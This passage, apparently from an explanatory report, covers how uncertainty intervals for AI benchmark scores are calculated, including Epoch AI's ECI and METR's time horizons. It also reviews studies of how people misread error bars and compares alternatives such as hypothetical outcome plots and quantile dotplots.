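where μ is the expected score as a fraction and σ is the benchmark's own level of scatter. The formula gives the most scatter at 50% and very little near 0% or 100%.

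Epoch AI estimates σ separately for each benchmark. Before fitting the data, it assumes a typical value of around 0.1. This example uses that value rather than the one fitted for ARC-AGI. With an expected score of 72%, the standard deviation is then 2 × 0.1 × √(0.72 × 0.28) = 0.09, or 9 points. If the uncertainty about ability follows a bell curve, combining it with this scatter gives a 90% prediction interval from about 51% to 89%, which is 38 points wide, compared with 25 for the expected score alone.

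Knowing the model's general ability more precisely would not narrow the 38-point interval by much. Even if its ECI were exactly 150, the scatter alone would leave a 90% interval of about 29 points. If a chart converts the published ECI interval into an error bar for a missing score without adding scatter, the bar will almost always be too narrow.

### Why two models have no ECI interval

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no credible intervals on the ECI because Epoch AI uses them to fix the scale. It stretches and shifts each posterior draw so that these two models score exactly 130 and 150. Their abilities are no more certain than those of similar models.

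Suppose that in one draw, before rescaling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.0, GPT-5 at 3.0 and a third model at 3.2. The third model is 1.1 times as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is, so its ECI is 130 + 1.1 × 20 = 152. In another draw, the three values are 1.2, 2.9 and 3.2, and the third model's ECI is 153.5. Its raw value is the same in both draws, so the change in its ECI comes entirely from the two anchors, but the third model's interval includes it.

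Each of the other intervals therefore describes a position relative to the anchors. Estimating one of GPT-5's missing scores by putting an ECI of exactly 150 into the benchmark's published curve gives a single expected score, with no uncertainty about ability. The remaining uncertainty is in the benchmark's difficulty and slope, so the estimate has to be calculated from the posterior draws of both.

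Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which have a different kind of 90% interval. *Epoch AI's Domain-specific ECI* describes the procedure for mathematics and software engineering. For each posterior draw of the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, Epoch AI makes ten new sets of results for each model by picking at random from the model's scores in that field, with repeats allowed, and refits the model's ability to each set. About 1,000 draws give 10,000 ability values, and the interval covers the middle 90%.

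The random picking, called bootstrapping, shows how much the estimate depends on which benchmarks the model was tested on. It works poorly with very few scores, and a model needs only two to get an index value for a field. With two scores, half of the new sets contain both, and the rest contain one of them twice. If the two scores happen to imply the same ability, bootstrapping adds almost no width to the interval, even though two results are little evidence. A short bar on a field-specific index could therefore mean that a model has many consistent results, or only two that agree by chance.

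### Bars near 100%

A symmetric error bar makes little sense near the end of a percentage scale. If BenchPress estimates a score of 95% and the interval extends 13.5 points to each side, it runs from 81.5% to 108.5%, but no model can score more than 100%.

The simplest fix for a bar that extends past 100% is to cut it off there. This doesn't reduce coverage, because no score can be above 100%. Artificial Analysis similarly cuts off its confidence intervals for AA-Briefcase ratings at zero. But readers can't tell how far a shortened bar would have extended, and the remaining part may still be the wrong shape, because an estimate of 95% can be too low by at most 5 points but too high by much more.

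Another option is to build the interval on the logit scale, which BenchPress already uses for its estimates, and then convert the ends back to percentages. An interval from 36.5% to 63.5% around 50% extends 0.55 to each side on that scale. The same distance around 95% gives an interval from about 92% to 97%, which stays below 100% and extends further below the estimate than above it. The calibration would also have to use errors on the logit scale, because an interval with 90% coverage when calibrated in percentage points may not keep that coverage when rebuilt on the logit scale.

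The standard formula for the error bar on a measured score breaks down at the very end of the scale. If a model solves all 40 problems on a test, the formula gives √(1 × 0 / 40) = 0. The chart then shows no error bar, and the score looks certain even though it is based on only 40 problems. The Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%, so the model might still fail almost one in ten problems of the same kind.

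## How people read error bars

Readers can misread an interval even when its author has calculated it correctly. Some mistakes concern the statistics behind the error bar, and researchers make these as well as students. Others come from how the chart looks. The experiments described here used opinion polls, snowfall forecasts, sliding boulders and made-up research results, and none showed people a chart of AI models. The evidence on AI charts comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Its staff have publicly asked people to take the wide intervals on its best-known chart seriously.

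### Overlapping bars as a significance test

Many people compare two results by checking whether their error bars overlap. They take a gap to mean that the difference is real, and an overlap to mean that it could be chance. If the 95% confidence intervals of two independent results don't overlap, the difference is statistically significant, meaning that a difference this large would come up less than 5% of the time if the true values were equal. But the difference can also be significant when the intervals overlap.

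Suppose one model scores 70% and another scores 80%, each on its own set of 200 questions. Their 95% intervals, about 64% to 76% and about 74% to 86%, overlap by roughly 2 points. The standard errors are 3.2 and 2.8 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 2.8²) = 4.3 points. The 10-point difference is 2.3 times that, more than the 1.96 needed for significance.

When two independent results have equal standard errors, the difference between them is still significant if their 95% intervals overlap by up to 29% of their length. If the bars show one standard error each way, the difference is significant only if the bars are separated by a gap of almost 40% of a bar's length or more.

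In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) tested whether scientists know how error bars look when two averages are only just significantly different. They invited researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals to a website that showed two averages with error bars, and asked them to adjust the figure until the difference was only just significant at the 5% level. From the answers of 473 people, Belia and colleagues concluded that many leading researchers had "severe misconceptions" about how error bars relate to significance. The respondents did not distinguish well between confidence intervals, which should overlap in the correct answer, and standard error bars, which should have a gap between them. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent published researchers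 in general, but people who feel unsure about statistics seem less likely to accept such an invitation.

The respondents also paid too little attention to whether the two averages came from separate groups or from the same people measured twice. This issue comes up constantly with AI benchmarks, because models usually answer the same questions. Suppose one model gets 140 of 200 questions right and a second gets 150 of the same 200. If the second model solves everything the first does plus ten more, chance is a poor explanation, because with two equally good models, ten questions would all favour the same model only about once in 500 times. If the second model instead gains 40 questions and loses 30, the difference could easily be chance. The two scores, and therefore their error bars, are the same in both cases.

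In *Inference by Eye*, Cumming and Finch (2005) offer seven "rules of eye" for figures with error bars. They advise readers to look for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest and to consider the study's design. For two models that answered the same questions, the relevant bar would be one around the difference between their scores.

### False statements about confidence intervals

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, asked people what a confidence interval means, without showing them a chart. The participants were 442 first-year psychology students who had not yet studied statistical inference, 34 master's students, and 120 researchers at three Dutch universities. A paper questionnaire described a fictional professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average. Participants marked six statements about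 the interval as true or false. The table paraphrases the statements and shows the share of each group that marked each one true.

| Statement | First-year students | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability that the true average is above 0 is at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The probability that the true average is 0 is below 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that the true average is 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
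| With 95% probability, the true average is in the range from 0.1 to 0.4 | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| With 95% confidence, the true average is in the range from 0.1 to 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| In 95% of repeated experiments, the true average would be between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 79% | 58% |

All six statements are false under the strict definition, because the 95% describes the procedure and gives no probability for this particular interval. The last statement sounds closest to the definition, but it wrongly implies that the true average changes from one experiment to the next, when only the interval does.

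The first-year students accepted 3.51 of the six statements on average, the master's students 3.24 and the researchers 3.45. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six. People's ratings of their own statistical experience were almost unrelated to the number of false statements they accepted (a correlation of 0.04).

The design makes these averages hard to interpret. The questionnaire had no correct statement and no "don't know" option, so anyone who guessed at random would accept three statements on average. Guessing probably explains much of the first-year students' result, since they had never learned what a confidence interval was, but the researchers may have got a similar number for a different reason. Miller and Ulrich also argued that some respondents could have understood the statements in an unusual but correct way. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) replied in *Continued misinterpretation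 of confidence intervals*.

The survey shows that few researchers apply the strict definition, but it's less clear how much harm this does on a chart of estimated scores. Saying there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between the two ends is wrong for a 95% confidence interval but right for a 95% credible interval. A reader who interprets the ECI's 90% credible interval this way is right, as long as Epoch AI's statistical model is right. A reader who expects the actual score to fall inside BenchPress's 90% prediction interval about nine times in ten is also right on average. Hoekstra and colleagues warn against treating confidence and credible intervals as interchangeable, but for estimated scores it would probably be a worse mistake to assume that the percentage accounts for errors the calculation left out.

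Most notably, 86% of researchers thought the hypothesis of a zero average was likely to be wrong. Hoekstra and colleagues take this as a sign that people see confidence intervals as just another way to run a significance test. This interpretation fits the results of Belia and colleagues.

### Values inside and outside a column

Suppose a bar chart shows Cedar's estimated Browse score of 50 as a solid column rising from zero, with an error bar from 36.5 to 63.5. Scores of 40 and 60 are both 10 points from the estimate, and a symmetrical interval gives no reason to think either is more likely. But people tend to judge 40, which falls inside the column, as more likely than 60, which falls above it. Newman and Scholl described this in 2012 as within-the-bar bias.

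*Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014) studied the bias in three experiments with 240 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants needed no statistical knowledge. They saw charts about election polls, weather forecasts or financial models. In one type of task, they judged how likely or surprising a possible outcome, marked in red, would be. Bar charts with error bars produced the bias, but the alternative displays, such as gradient plots that fade out as values become less plausible, did not.

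In another type of task, participants saw forecasts for two cities and guessed which one would get more snow. Error bars made them more confident in their guesses than the data justified. Correll and Gleicher criticise error bars as "all or nothing" because they show only whether a value is inside or outside the range, with no difference between values near the middle and values just inside the end. This may explain the overconfidence, because a small shift in one forecast can turn an overlap into a gap and make a doubtful difference look certain.

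If the bias carries over to AI charts, a reader of the Cedar chart would give too much weight to scores below 50 and underestimate Cedar's chance of beating Dogwood, which scored 52. The easiest precaution is to plot a dot instead of a column, because a dot has no filled area on one side. People who study error bars often do this too. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, whose experiments are described below, avoided columns to prevent the bias.

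### The ends of the bar as hard limits

Some readers take the ends of a range as the lowest and highest values that can occur. Weather forecasts make this mistake easy, because a range of 12 to 18 degrees could be either an uncertain forecast of one temperature or the day's low and high. Hoekstra and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Fidler in which students misread confidence intervals in more than half of cases, for instance as the range of the observed scores.

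On a chart of estimated scores, treating the ends of an error bar as limits on the actual score leads to false certainty. If the chart has 30 estimated scores with accurate 90% prediction intervals, about three of the actual scores should fall outside their intervals. A reader who sees that Cedar's interval ends at 63.5 might wrongly conclude that Cedar could not score 65.

People can also misjudge how likely the values inside the range are. In a 2010 study by Kalinowski, a third of the graduate students thought that every value inside a confidence interval was equally likely. Under a bell curve, the middle half of a 95% interval holds about 70% of the interval's probability. BenchPress's errors are even more concentrated near zero. Half are below 4.63 points, while its typical 90% interval extends 13.5 points each way, so the middle third of a bar contains the actual score roughly half the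 time. A reader who thinks all values in the bar are equally likely would put that chance at about 30%, and would therefore trust the estimate too little.

A quarter of Kalinowski's students also had trouble with how the confidence level affects the width of the interval. With the same data, a 95% interval is always wider than a 90% one, because it has to contain the true value more often. If a chart takes 90% intervals from Epoch AI and 95% intervals from Artificial Analysis, a reader who doesn't know this could easily think the Epoch AI estimates are more precise than they are.

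### Intervals for an average and intervals for outcomes

Error bars can mislead people even about very precisely measured data. A confidence interval for an average gets shorter as the sample grows, but individual outcomes vary as much as before. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (2020), Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman tested how people judge an individual outcome when they see an interval for the average.

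In the first experiment, participants imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent called Blorg. Whoever slid a boulder further across the ice would win 250 "Ice Dollars". A standard boulder slid 100 metres on average. Participants could rent a special boulder that averaged 104 metres, but both kinds had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres from one slide to the next. With the special boulder, they would win 57% of the time instead of 50%. A player who wanted to maximise expected winnings should have paid up to 250 × (0.57 − 0.50) = 17.5 Ice Dollars to rent it.

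Each participant saw one of two charts of the same data. One chart showed 95% confidence intervals for the average of 1,000 slides, which extended about 1 metre each way. The other showed 95% prediction intervals for a single slide, which extended 30 metres each way. The caption either explained only the interval on the chart or gave the figures for both kinds of interval. Participants then used a slider to set the most they would pay for the special boulder and estimated how often they would win with it.

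Hofman and colleagues had 2,351 participants after excluding people who had taken part in a pilot. They kept the 1,743 who correctly answered that they would win half of their games with the standard boulder. They found similar results when they included the others.

| Result | Chart with confidence intervals | Chart with prediction intervals | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer, caption explains one interval | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |
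| Average offer, caption explains both | 72 | 54 | 17.5 |
| Average estimated chance of winning, caption explains one interval | 86% | 67% | 57% |

Both groups offered too much, perhaps because the slider started at its maximum of 250. But it started there for everyone, so the starting point doesn't explain why people with the confidence interval chart offered 30 Ice Dollars more.

This is probably because many participants took the bars to show where individual slides would land. On the confidence interval chart, the bar for the standard boulder ran from about 99 to 101 metres and the bar for the special boulder from about 103 to 105. If those had been the ranges for single slides, the special boulder would have slid farther almost every time. To get the actual spread of slides from this chart, a reader has to multiply the length of the bars by the square root of 1,000, or about 32, which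 few people would think to do.

In the second experiment, Hofman and colleagues tested this with more displays and a larger advantage. They recruited 2,400 people and kept 1,830 after the same attention check. For some of them, the special boulder slid an average of 116 metres instead of 104, which raised the chance of winning to 76% and the fair price to 65 Ice Dollars. The researchers reused the two charts from the first experiment and added a confidence interval chart with the axis stretched to cover the range of individual slides, and an animation of individual slides.

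With the small advantage, people offered an average of 88 Ice Dollars when they saw ordinary confidence intervals, 70 when they saw confidence intervals on the stretched axis, 52 when they saw prediction intervals and 49 when they saw the animation. Stretching the axis therefore removed about half of the difference in offers between confidence and prediction intervals. With the large advantage, people who saw prediction intervals or the animation offered close to the fair price, while both confidence interval groups still offered too much.

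People who saw ordinary confidence intervals also hardly changed their answers when the advantage was larger. On average, they put their chance of winning only 3 percentage points higher with the large advantage than with the small one, compared with 10 points higher for people who saw prediction intervals. The correct increase was 19 points. The confidence interval group's increase was small partly because many of their answers were already near 100% with the small advantage and could not rise much further.

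Finally, participants distributed 100 balls over 20 distances to show where they thought 100 slides would land. All the groups got the average distances about right but differed on the spread. With the small advantage, the true standard deviation was 15.3 metres. The standard deviations of participants' distributions averaged about 11 metres in the confidence interval groups and about 17.5 metres in the groups that saw prediction intervals or the animation.

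These averages probably hide large differences between people. If everyone had imagined the correct average distances and a standard deviation of 11 metres, they should have estimated their chance of winning with the small advantage at about 60%. Their answers were much higher, which suggests that some participants imagined hardly any variation, while others understood the chart reasonably well.

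The experiments asked about a single game, which is the kind of question prediction intervals answer. Someone choosing a boulder for a thousand games would care about the average distance, so the confidence interval would be more useful. The participants were online workers in the United States with no particular expertise, but Hofman and colleagues suspected that scientists make the same mistake. When they plotted their own results with both kinds of error bars, the effect looked larger to them with standard errors, even though they knew it was the same.

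A measured benchmark score can create the same illusion. Suppose two models score 70% and 80% on a test with 20,000 questions. Their 95% confidence intervals extend only about 0.6 points each way, so the scores would look far apart on a chart. But if the models' successes are unrelated, the stronger model does better on only 24% of questions, does worse on 14%, and gets the same result on the other 62%. Someone choosing a model for a single job could easily expect a much bigger advantage.

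This kind of misreading would probably mislead readers less for estimated scores than in the boulder game. In the earlier ARC-AGI example, the interval for the expected score was 25 points wide and the interval for an actual score was 38. A reader who mistook the first for the second would underestimate the width by about a third. In the boulder game, the intervals differed by a factor of 32.

### Where error bars and explanations help

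Many of these studies compare how people read error bars with an ideal reading, but a chart designer has to choose between error bars and the alternatives. Readers would probably do no better with a bare statement about statistical significance. Fidler and Loftus (2009), in *Why Figures with Error Bars Should Replace p Values*, found that students were more likely to conclude wrongly that there was no effect when they saw significance test results than when they saw confidence intervals for the same data. A non-significant result only means that the data could not rule out chance. Hoekstra and colleagues found a similar pattern among researchers in a 2012 experiment. However, about 30% of the students in Fidler and Loftus's work still took an interval that included zero to mean "no effect".

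The same could apply to capability reports. If a report states that Cedar and Dogwood did not differ significantly on Browse, readers may conclude that they are equally good. An error bar 27 points wide makes it more obvious that nobody knows which is better.

The boulder experiments also show that error bars can work well when they represent the quantity readers need. When the advantage was large, people who saw prediction intervals estimated their chance of winning more or less correctly, and did about as well as people who saw the animation.

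Adding one or two sentences of explanation to the caption also helps. When the caption described both kinds of interval, the gap between the two groups' offers fell from 30 to 18 Ice Dollars. The gap between their estimated chances of winning shrank even more, from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.40. The chart still had some effect, so the safest choice is to plot the right interval.

Interactive charts are another option. Hofman and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Hullman, Kay and others in which laypeople made a different mistake, greatly overestimating how much an average would vary from one sample to another. They overestimated it less when they could compare their expectations with the distribution the data implied.

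The evidence for general statistical education is weaker. In the Hoekstra survey, researchers did not do much better than students who had never taken a statistics class. But the survey tested definitions, and people may learn to read a particular type of chart without being able to define the interval on it. Short, specific instructions like those of Cumming and Finch therefore seem more promising than a general course.

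Even a well-trained reader needs to know what an error bar shows. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of papers published in *Nature Methods* in 2012. In that review, 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations, and 5% had no explanation. Only one showed a 95% confidence interval. Correll and Gleicher found at least six kinds of error bar in papers from 2010 to 2013 at InfoVis, a leading conference on data visualisation. With 100 observations, a bar for one standard deviation is ten times as long as a bar for one standard error, so a reader who guesses wrong can reach a different conclusion.

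### How people have read METR's time horizons

METR's best-known chart shows the "time horizons" of AI models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's results on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It calculates a 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping the tasks and attempts.

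The intervals are very wide. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors wrote that many people "overstate the precision" of such measurements. The author wrote "we mean those error bars" about the Opus 4.5 interval, and said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The author added that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

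A month later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 attracted even more attention. It was about 12 hours, twice as long as the estimate for GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. Lee (2026) argues in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this result did a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress. But the interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months, that range spans roughly two years of progress.

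Several METR researchers asked people not to focus on the 12-hour figure. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein wrote on Twitter. Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake and lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who also works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally either. The benchmark had few very long tasks, and METR had only guessed how long many of them would take a human.

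These statements are the views of the people who made the chart, and they don't show how many readers overlooked the intervals or why. Some readers may have misunderstood the error bars, but others may never have seen them. Lee says he found the interval for Opus 4.6 by hovering over its dot on METR's website, so anyone who saw only a headline with the number 12 would have missed it.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake. The interval for Opus 4.6 includes 6 hours, roughly the estimate for GPT-5.2, so a reader who relies on overlap might conclude that the newer model may be no better. Lee is confident that it is better but unsure by how much. The models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set would affect both estimates. METR also wrote in its January note that error bars for comparisons between models are somewhat smaller than the bars for each model alone.

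It matters whether people look at the interval or only at the dot, because most of the known problems with the estimates make them too high. METR (2026) examined these problems in March. The confidence interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for errors in the recorded task lengths. Correcting those errors could lower the 50% time horizons of the best models by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent estimates by up to 35%. Without the publicly available tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. These alternatives generally still fall inside the wide intervals, so a reader who remembers "5 to 66 hours" has allowed for them, while one who remembers only "12 hours" probably has a number that is too high.

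In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it also added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. The page also answers questions from people who misunderstand the measure itself, for example by taking it as the length of time an AI can work on its own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the chart's next version in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this version includes tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original set, which addresses the shortage of long tasks more directly than the notice does.

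## Hypothetical outcome plots and other ways to show a distribution

Readers of error bars have to guess how likely the values inside and outside the range are. Other displays show the whole distribution, violin plots through width and gradient plots through shading. Hypothetical outcome plots and quantile dotplots show it as separate outcomes that people can count.

### One estimate shown three ways

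Cedar's estimated Browse score is 50, with a 90% prediction interval from 36.5 to 63.5. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is 13.5 / 1.645 = 8.2 points. That gives Cedar about a 40% chance of scoring above Dogwood's measured 52, which very few readers could work out from an error bar.

A hypothetical outcome plot (HOP) is an animation of possible results. Hullman, Resnick and Adar introduced the name and reported the first experiment in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (2015). Making a HOP for Cedar takes four steps.

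1. Draw one score at random from the distribution. Say it is 57.

2. Plot that score as a single line, with no error bar. This is the first frame.

3. Draw a new score, say 45, and plot it in the next frame. The axis stays the same, so only the line moves.

4. Keep going, with a new frame every 400 milliseconds or so.

A viewer estimates Cedar's chance of beating Dogwood by counting the frames in which Cedar's line is above 52 and dividing that count by the number of frames watched.

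A quantile dotplot is a still picture. To make one with 20 dots, the designer cuts the distribution into 20 slices, each with a 5% chance of containing the score, puts a dot in the middle of each slice, and stacks dots with similar values. Cedar's lowest dots are at about 34, 38 and 41, and its highest is at 66.

The table shows Cedar's distribution in all three forms, with the scores listed down the side. The last column lists which of ten HOP frames had a score in each row's range.

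| Browse score | Error bar | 20-dot plot | Ten HOP frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64–68 | | ● | |
| 60–64 | │ | ● | 4 |
| 56–60 | │ | ●●● | 1, 9 |
| 52–56 | │ | ●●● | 5, 7 |
| 48–52 | ◆ | ●●●● | 3, 10 |
| 44–48 | │ | ●●● | 2, 8 |
| 40–44 | │ | ●●● | |
| 36–40 | │ | ● | 6 |
| 32–36 | | ● | |

Eight of the 20 dots are above 52, which gives the correct 40%. One dot lies beyond each end of the error bar, because a 90% interval leaves out 5% on each side.

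Cedar beats Dogwood in five of the ten frames, which suggests a probability of 50%. Ten frames are too few for a good estimate, because about a third of the time they would suggest at most 20% or at least 60%. Hullman and colleagues calculate that when an event's true probability is 66%, a viewer who counts 25 frames without mistakes will usually get within 19 percentage points of it, and one who counts 100 will usually get within 9. The dotplot has no such random error, because its dots have fixed positions, but it can only show probabilities in steps of 5%.

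A violin plot is widest at the most likely values, and a gradient plot is darkest there. Both show every possible value, but readers have to compare areas or shades to estimate a probability. The blog post *Subtleties of discretized density plots* recommends marks that readers can count, because people often misjudge areas.

### Comparing two or three quantities

Hullman and colleagues showed 288 Mechanical Turk workers made-up measurements of chemicals in vials of seawater. A third saw the data as HOPs, a third as violin plots and a third as error bars. The error bars covered 95% of the vials, so they worked like prediction intervals for a single vial. They were drawn without columns, so there was no within-the-bar bias. Each HOP frame showed one vial, and people could pause the animation or step through it.

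Some questions asked how often a vial would contain more chemical B than chemical A, or more B than both A and C. The table shows the average error in percentage points. The last column gives the error of someone who ignores the chart and always answers 50%.

| Question (correct answer) | HOP | Violin plot | Error bar | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B above A (59%) | 11 | 37 | 38 | 9 |
| B above A (76%) | 13 | 35 | 42 | 26 |
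| B above A (96%) | 9 | 45 | 54 | 46 |
| B above A, correlated (85%) | 10 | 63 | 60 | 35 |
| B above A and C (66%) | 14 | 37 | 36 | 16 |

People did far better with HOPs than with the other displays. With error bars and violin plots, they nearly always did worse than if they had ignored the chart. Many gave answers below 50% even though B had the higher average. These results were so bad that Hullman and colleagues checked their instructions and data for a mistake, but they found nothing obvious. They suspect that many people didn't know how to work out the answer, and that some gave the difference between the averages instead.

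In the fourth question, vials with a lot of A also tended to have a lot of B. Separate error bars can't show this correlation, so even someone who read the bars perfectly but assumed that A and B were unrelated would have answered 59%, 26 points too low. A HOP preserves this correlation because each frame shows A and B from the same vial. Joint draws for several AI models work the same way, and they matter most in rankings.

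HOPs had no such advantage for a single quantity. When the measurements varied widely, people's estimates of the average were off by 9.6 units with HOPs, 4.2 with violin plots and 2.1 with error bars. This is probably because an error bar marks the average, while HOP viewers have to work it out from a moving line. HOPs were also slightly worse for estimating how often a widely varying measurement would fall between two values, with an error of 17 points, against 14 for violin plots and 13 for error bars. When the measurements varied little, error bars were worst for that question, with an error of 29 points against 20 for HOPs.

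If Dogwood's measured score of 52 is treated as exact, comparing it with Cedar's estimate involves only one uncertain quantity. One of the seawater tasks was almost identical. It asked how often a measurement would pass a threshold 0.29 standard deviations from the average, compared with 0.24 for Cedar. The correct answer was 39%. The average errors were 13 points with HOPs, 11 with error bars and 10 with violin plots, and the differences were not significant. HOPs are therefore more promising for comparing two estimated scores than for showing one.

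### Judging a trend

*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) tested whether HOPs help people recognise a trend. Participants played a newspaper editor who had to decide whether a bar chart of monthly job figures showed growth. Next to the chart were two reference displays, one for a steady job market that adds an average of 150,000 jobs a month and one for a market in which that average rises from 150,000 to 350,000 over the year. Single months varied with a standard deviation of 95,000 jobs, so a growing market could easily produce a year that looked flat.

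In the first experiment, 50 people judged 60 charts with error bars on the reference displays and 60 charts with HOPs. The researchers measured the evidence in each chart by how many times more likely the figures were under one trend than under the other. People needed a ratio roughly five times smaller with HOPs than with error bars to be right about 75% of the time. The 95% interval for that difference was wide, from about 1.4 to 15 times.

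This experiment couldn't show whether the animation or the use of separate outcomes made the difference. The second experiment compared HOPs with a static chart of 50 overlaid lines, each showing one possible year. People still did better with HOPs when each frame lasted 400 milliseconds. With 100-millisecond frames, the advantage was smaller and could have been chance. Most people did about equally well with all the displays. The difference came mainly from a small group who could hardly do the task, most of whom had seen the static lines.

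### Quantile dotplots and bus arrivals

In *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016), Kay, Kola and colleagues developed quantile dotplots for phone screens. Someone who sees that a bus is due in ten minutes may want to know whether there is time to get a coffee first, and an animation would be too slow for that.

The researchers asked 541 people, most of them users of a bus app, questions such as how likely the bus was to arrive within ten minutes. They compared dotplots with 20 and 100 dots, a density plot (a smooth curve that is highest at the most likely times) and a stripeplot (50 thin lines that are closest together at those times). On average, people slightly overestimated the probabilities with all four displays. The displays differed mainly in how much people's answers varied. For a true probability of 50%, the standard deviation was 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with 100 dots or the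 density plot, and 16 with the stripeplot.

More dots didn't help, probably because people stop counting and judge the area instead. With 20 dots, a stack rarely has more than five, and people can recognise groups that small at a glance. Participants were also most confident with 20 dots, and it was the only display where greater confidence went with smaller errors, though the correlation was weak. But they rated the 20-dot display less attractive than the density plot (43 out of 100, against 66).

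*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested whether dotplots also lead to better decisions. Each of the 408 participants used one type of display throughout and decided up to 40 times when to go to the bus stop. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for each minute of television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, but lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop. After each decision they learned when the bus had come, and their coins became a real bonus.

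By the end, people who saw 50-dot plots made decisions worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average. People who saw only a single predicted time averaged 5 percentage points less, so the dots closed more than half of the gap to the best possible payoff. People did nearly as well with 20-dot plots and with curves that showed the chance of still catching the bus at each moment. They did worse with density plots and intervals.

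The results for text were less consistent. Some people read a sentence giving a time and the chance that the bus would arrive then or later. When the stated chance was 60% or 99%, they did almost as well as people shown 20 dots, but when it was 85% they did little better than people given no uncertainty information. Fernandes and colleagues think a single probability level can't suit every decision. The same problem affects a 90% error bar on a benchmark chart, because a reader who can accept a one-in-four risk needs a different cut-off from a reader who can accept a one-in-a-hundred risk.

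The evidence for violin and gradient plots is weaker. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites the Correll and Gleicher experiments as evidence that both types of plot bring people's judgements closer to the actual probabilities. But those experiments compared the plots with columns, and in the seawater experiment, violin plots were no better than error bars without columns for comparing quantities. Kay and colleagues left gradient plots out of their study because shades are harder to read than heights or widths.

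### Better estimates without better decisions

*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) found that a display that helps people estimate probabilities doesn't necessarily help them make decisions, contrary to what the bus experiments suggest. In the study, 622 people managed an imaginary sports team. Each chart showed the points the team might score with and without a new player. Participants estimated how often the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million for the player to improve their chance of a $3.17 million award.

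Without the player, the team had a 50% chance of winning the award. The player was worth buying only if that chance rose above 50% + 1/3.17, or about 82%. A player who met this standard would improve the team's score about 74% of the time.

Dotplots with 20 dots gave the best estimates, with an average error of 8.6 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for density plots, 14.0 for HOPs and 14.8 for 95% intervals. But dotplots did not clearly lead to the best decisions. When the distributions were narrow, people made the least biased decisions with density plots or with dotplots that had a line marking the average. When the distributions were wide, people bought players too readily with every display, and the least biased decisions came from density plots and intervals without such a line. Many people who were bad at estimating probabilities made good decisions.

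Their own descriptions help to explain this. Of the 442 people who described their method in enough detail, 81% said they relied on the distance between the two distributions or between their averages, and only 8% said they compared that distance with how spread out the distributions were. Of the 121 HOP viewers, 19 counted how often the two teams changed places, which is the best way to read a HOP. Relying on distance fits the excessive buying. For the same probability, wide distributions have to be further apart than narrow ones, so people who look only at distance will think a player is more useful when the distributions are wide.

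A reader with the same habit would ignore the uncertainty in Cedar's estimate and conclude from Cedar's 50 and Dogwood's 52 that Dogwood is slightly better. That uncertainty affects Cedar's chance of beating Dogwood, which is 40% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and 16% with a standard deviation of 2.

The experiment may exaggerate the gap between estimates and decisions. Kale and colleagues paid participants for good decisions but not for accurate estimates, so some may have put less effort into estimating. The two tasks also required different probabilities. Participants estimated the chance of beating the old team, but their decision depended on the chance of reaching the score needed for the award.

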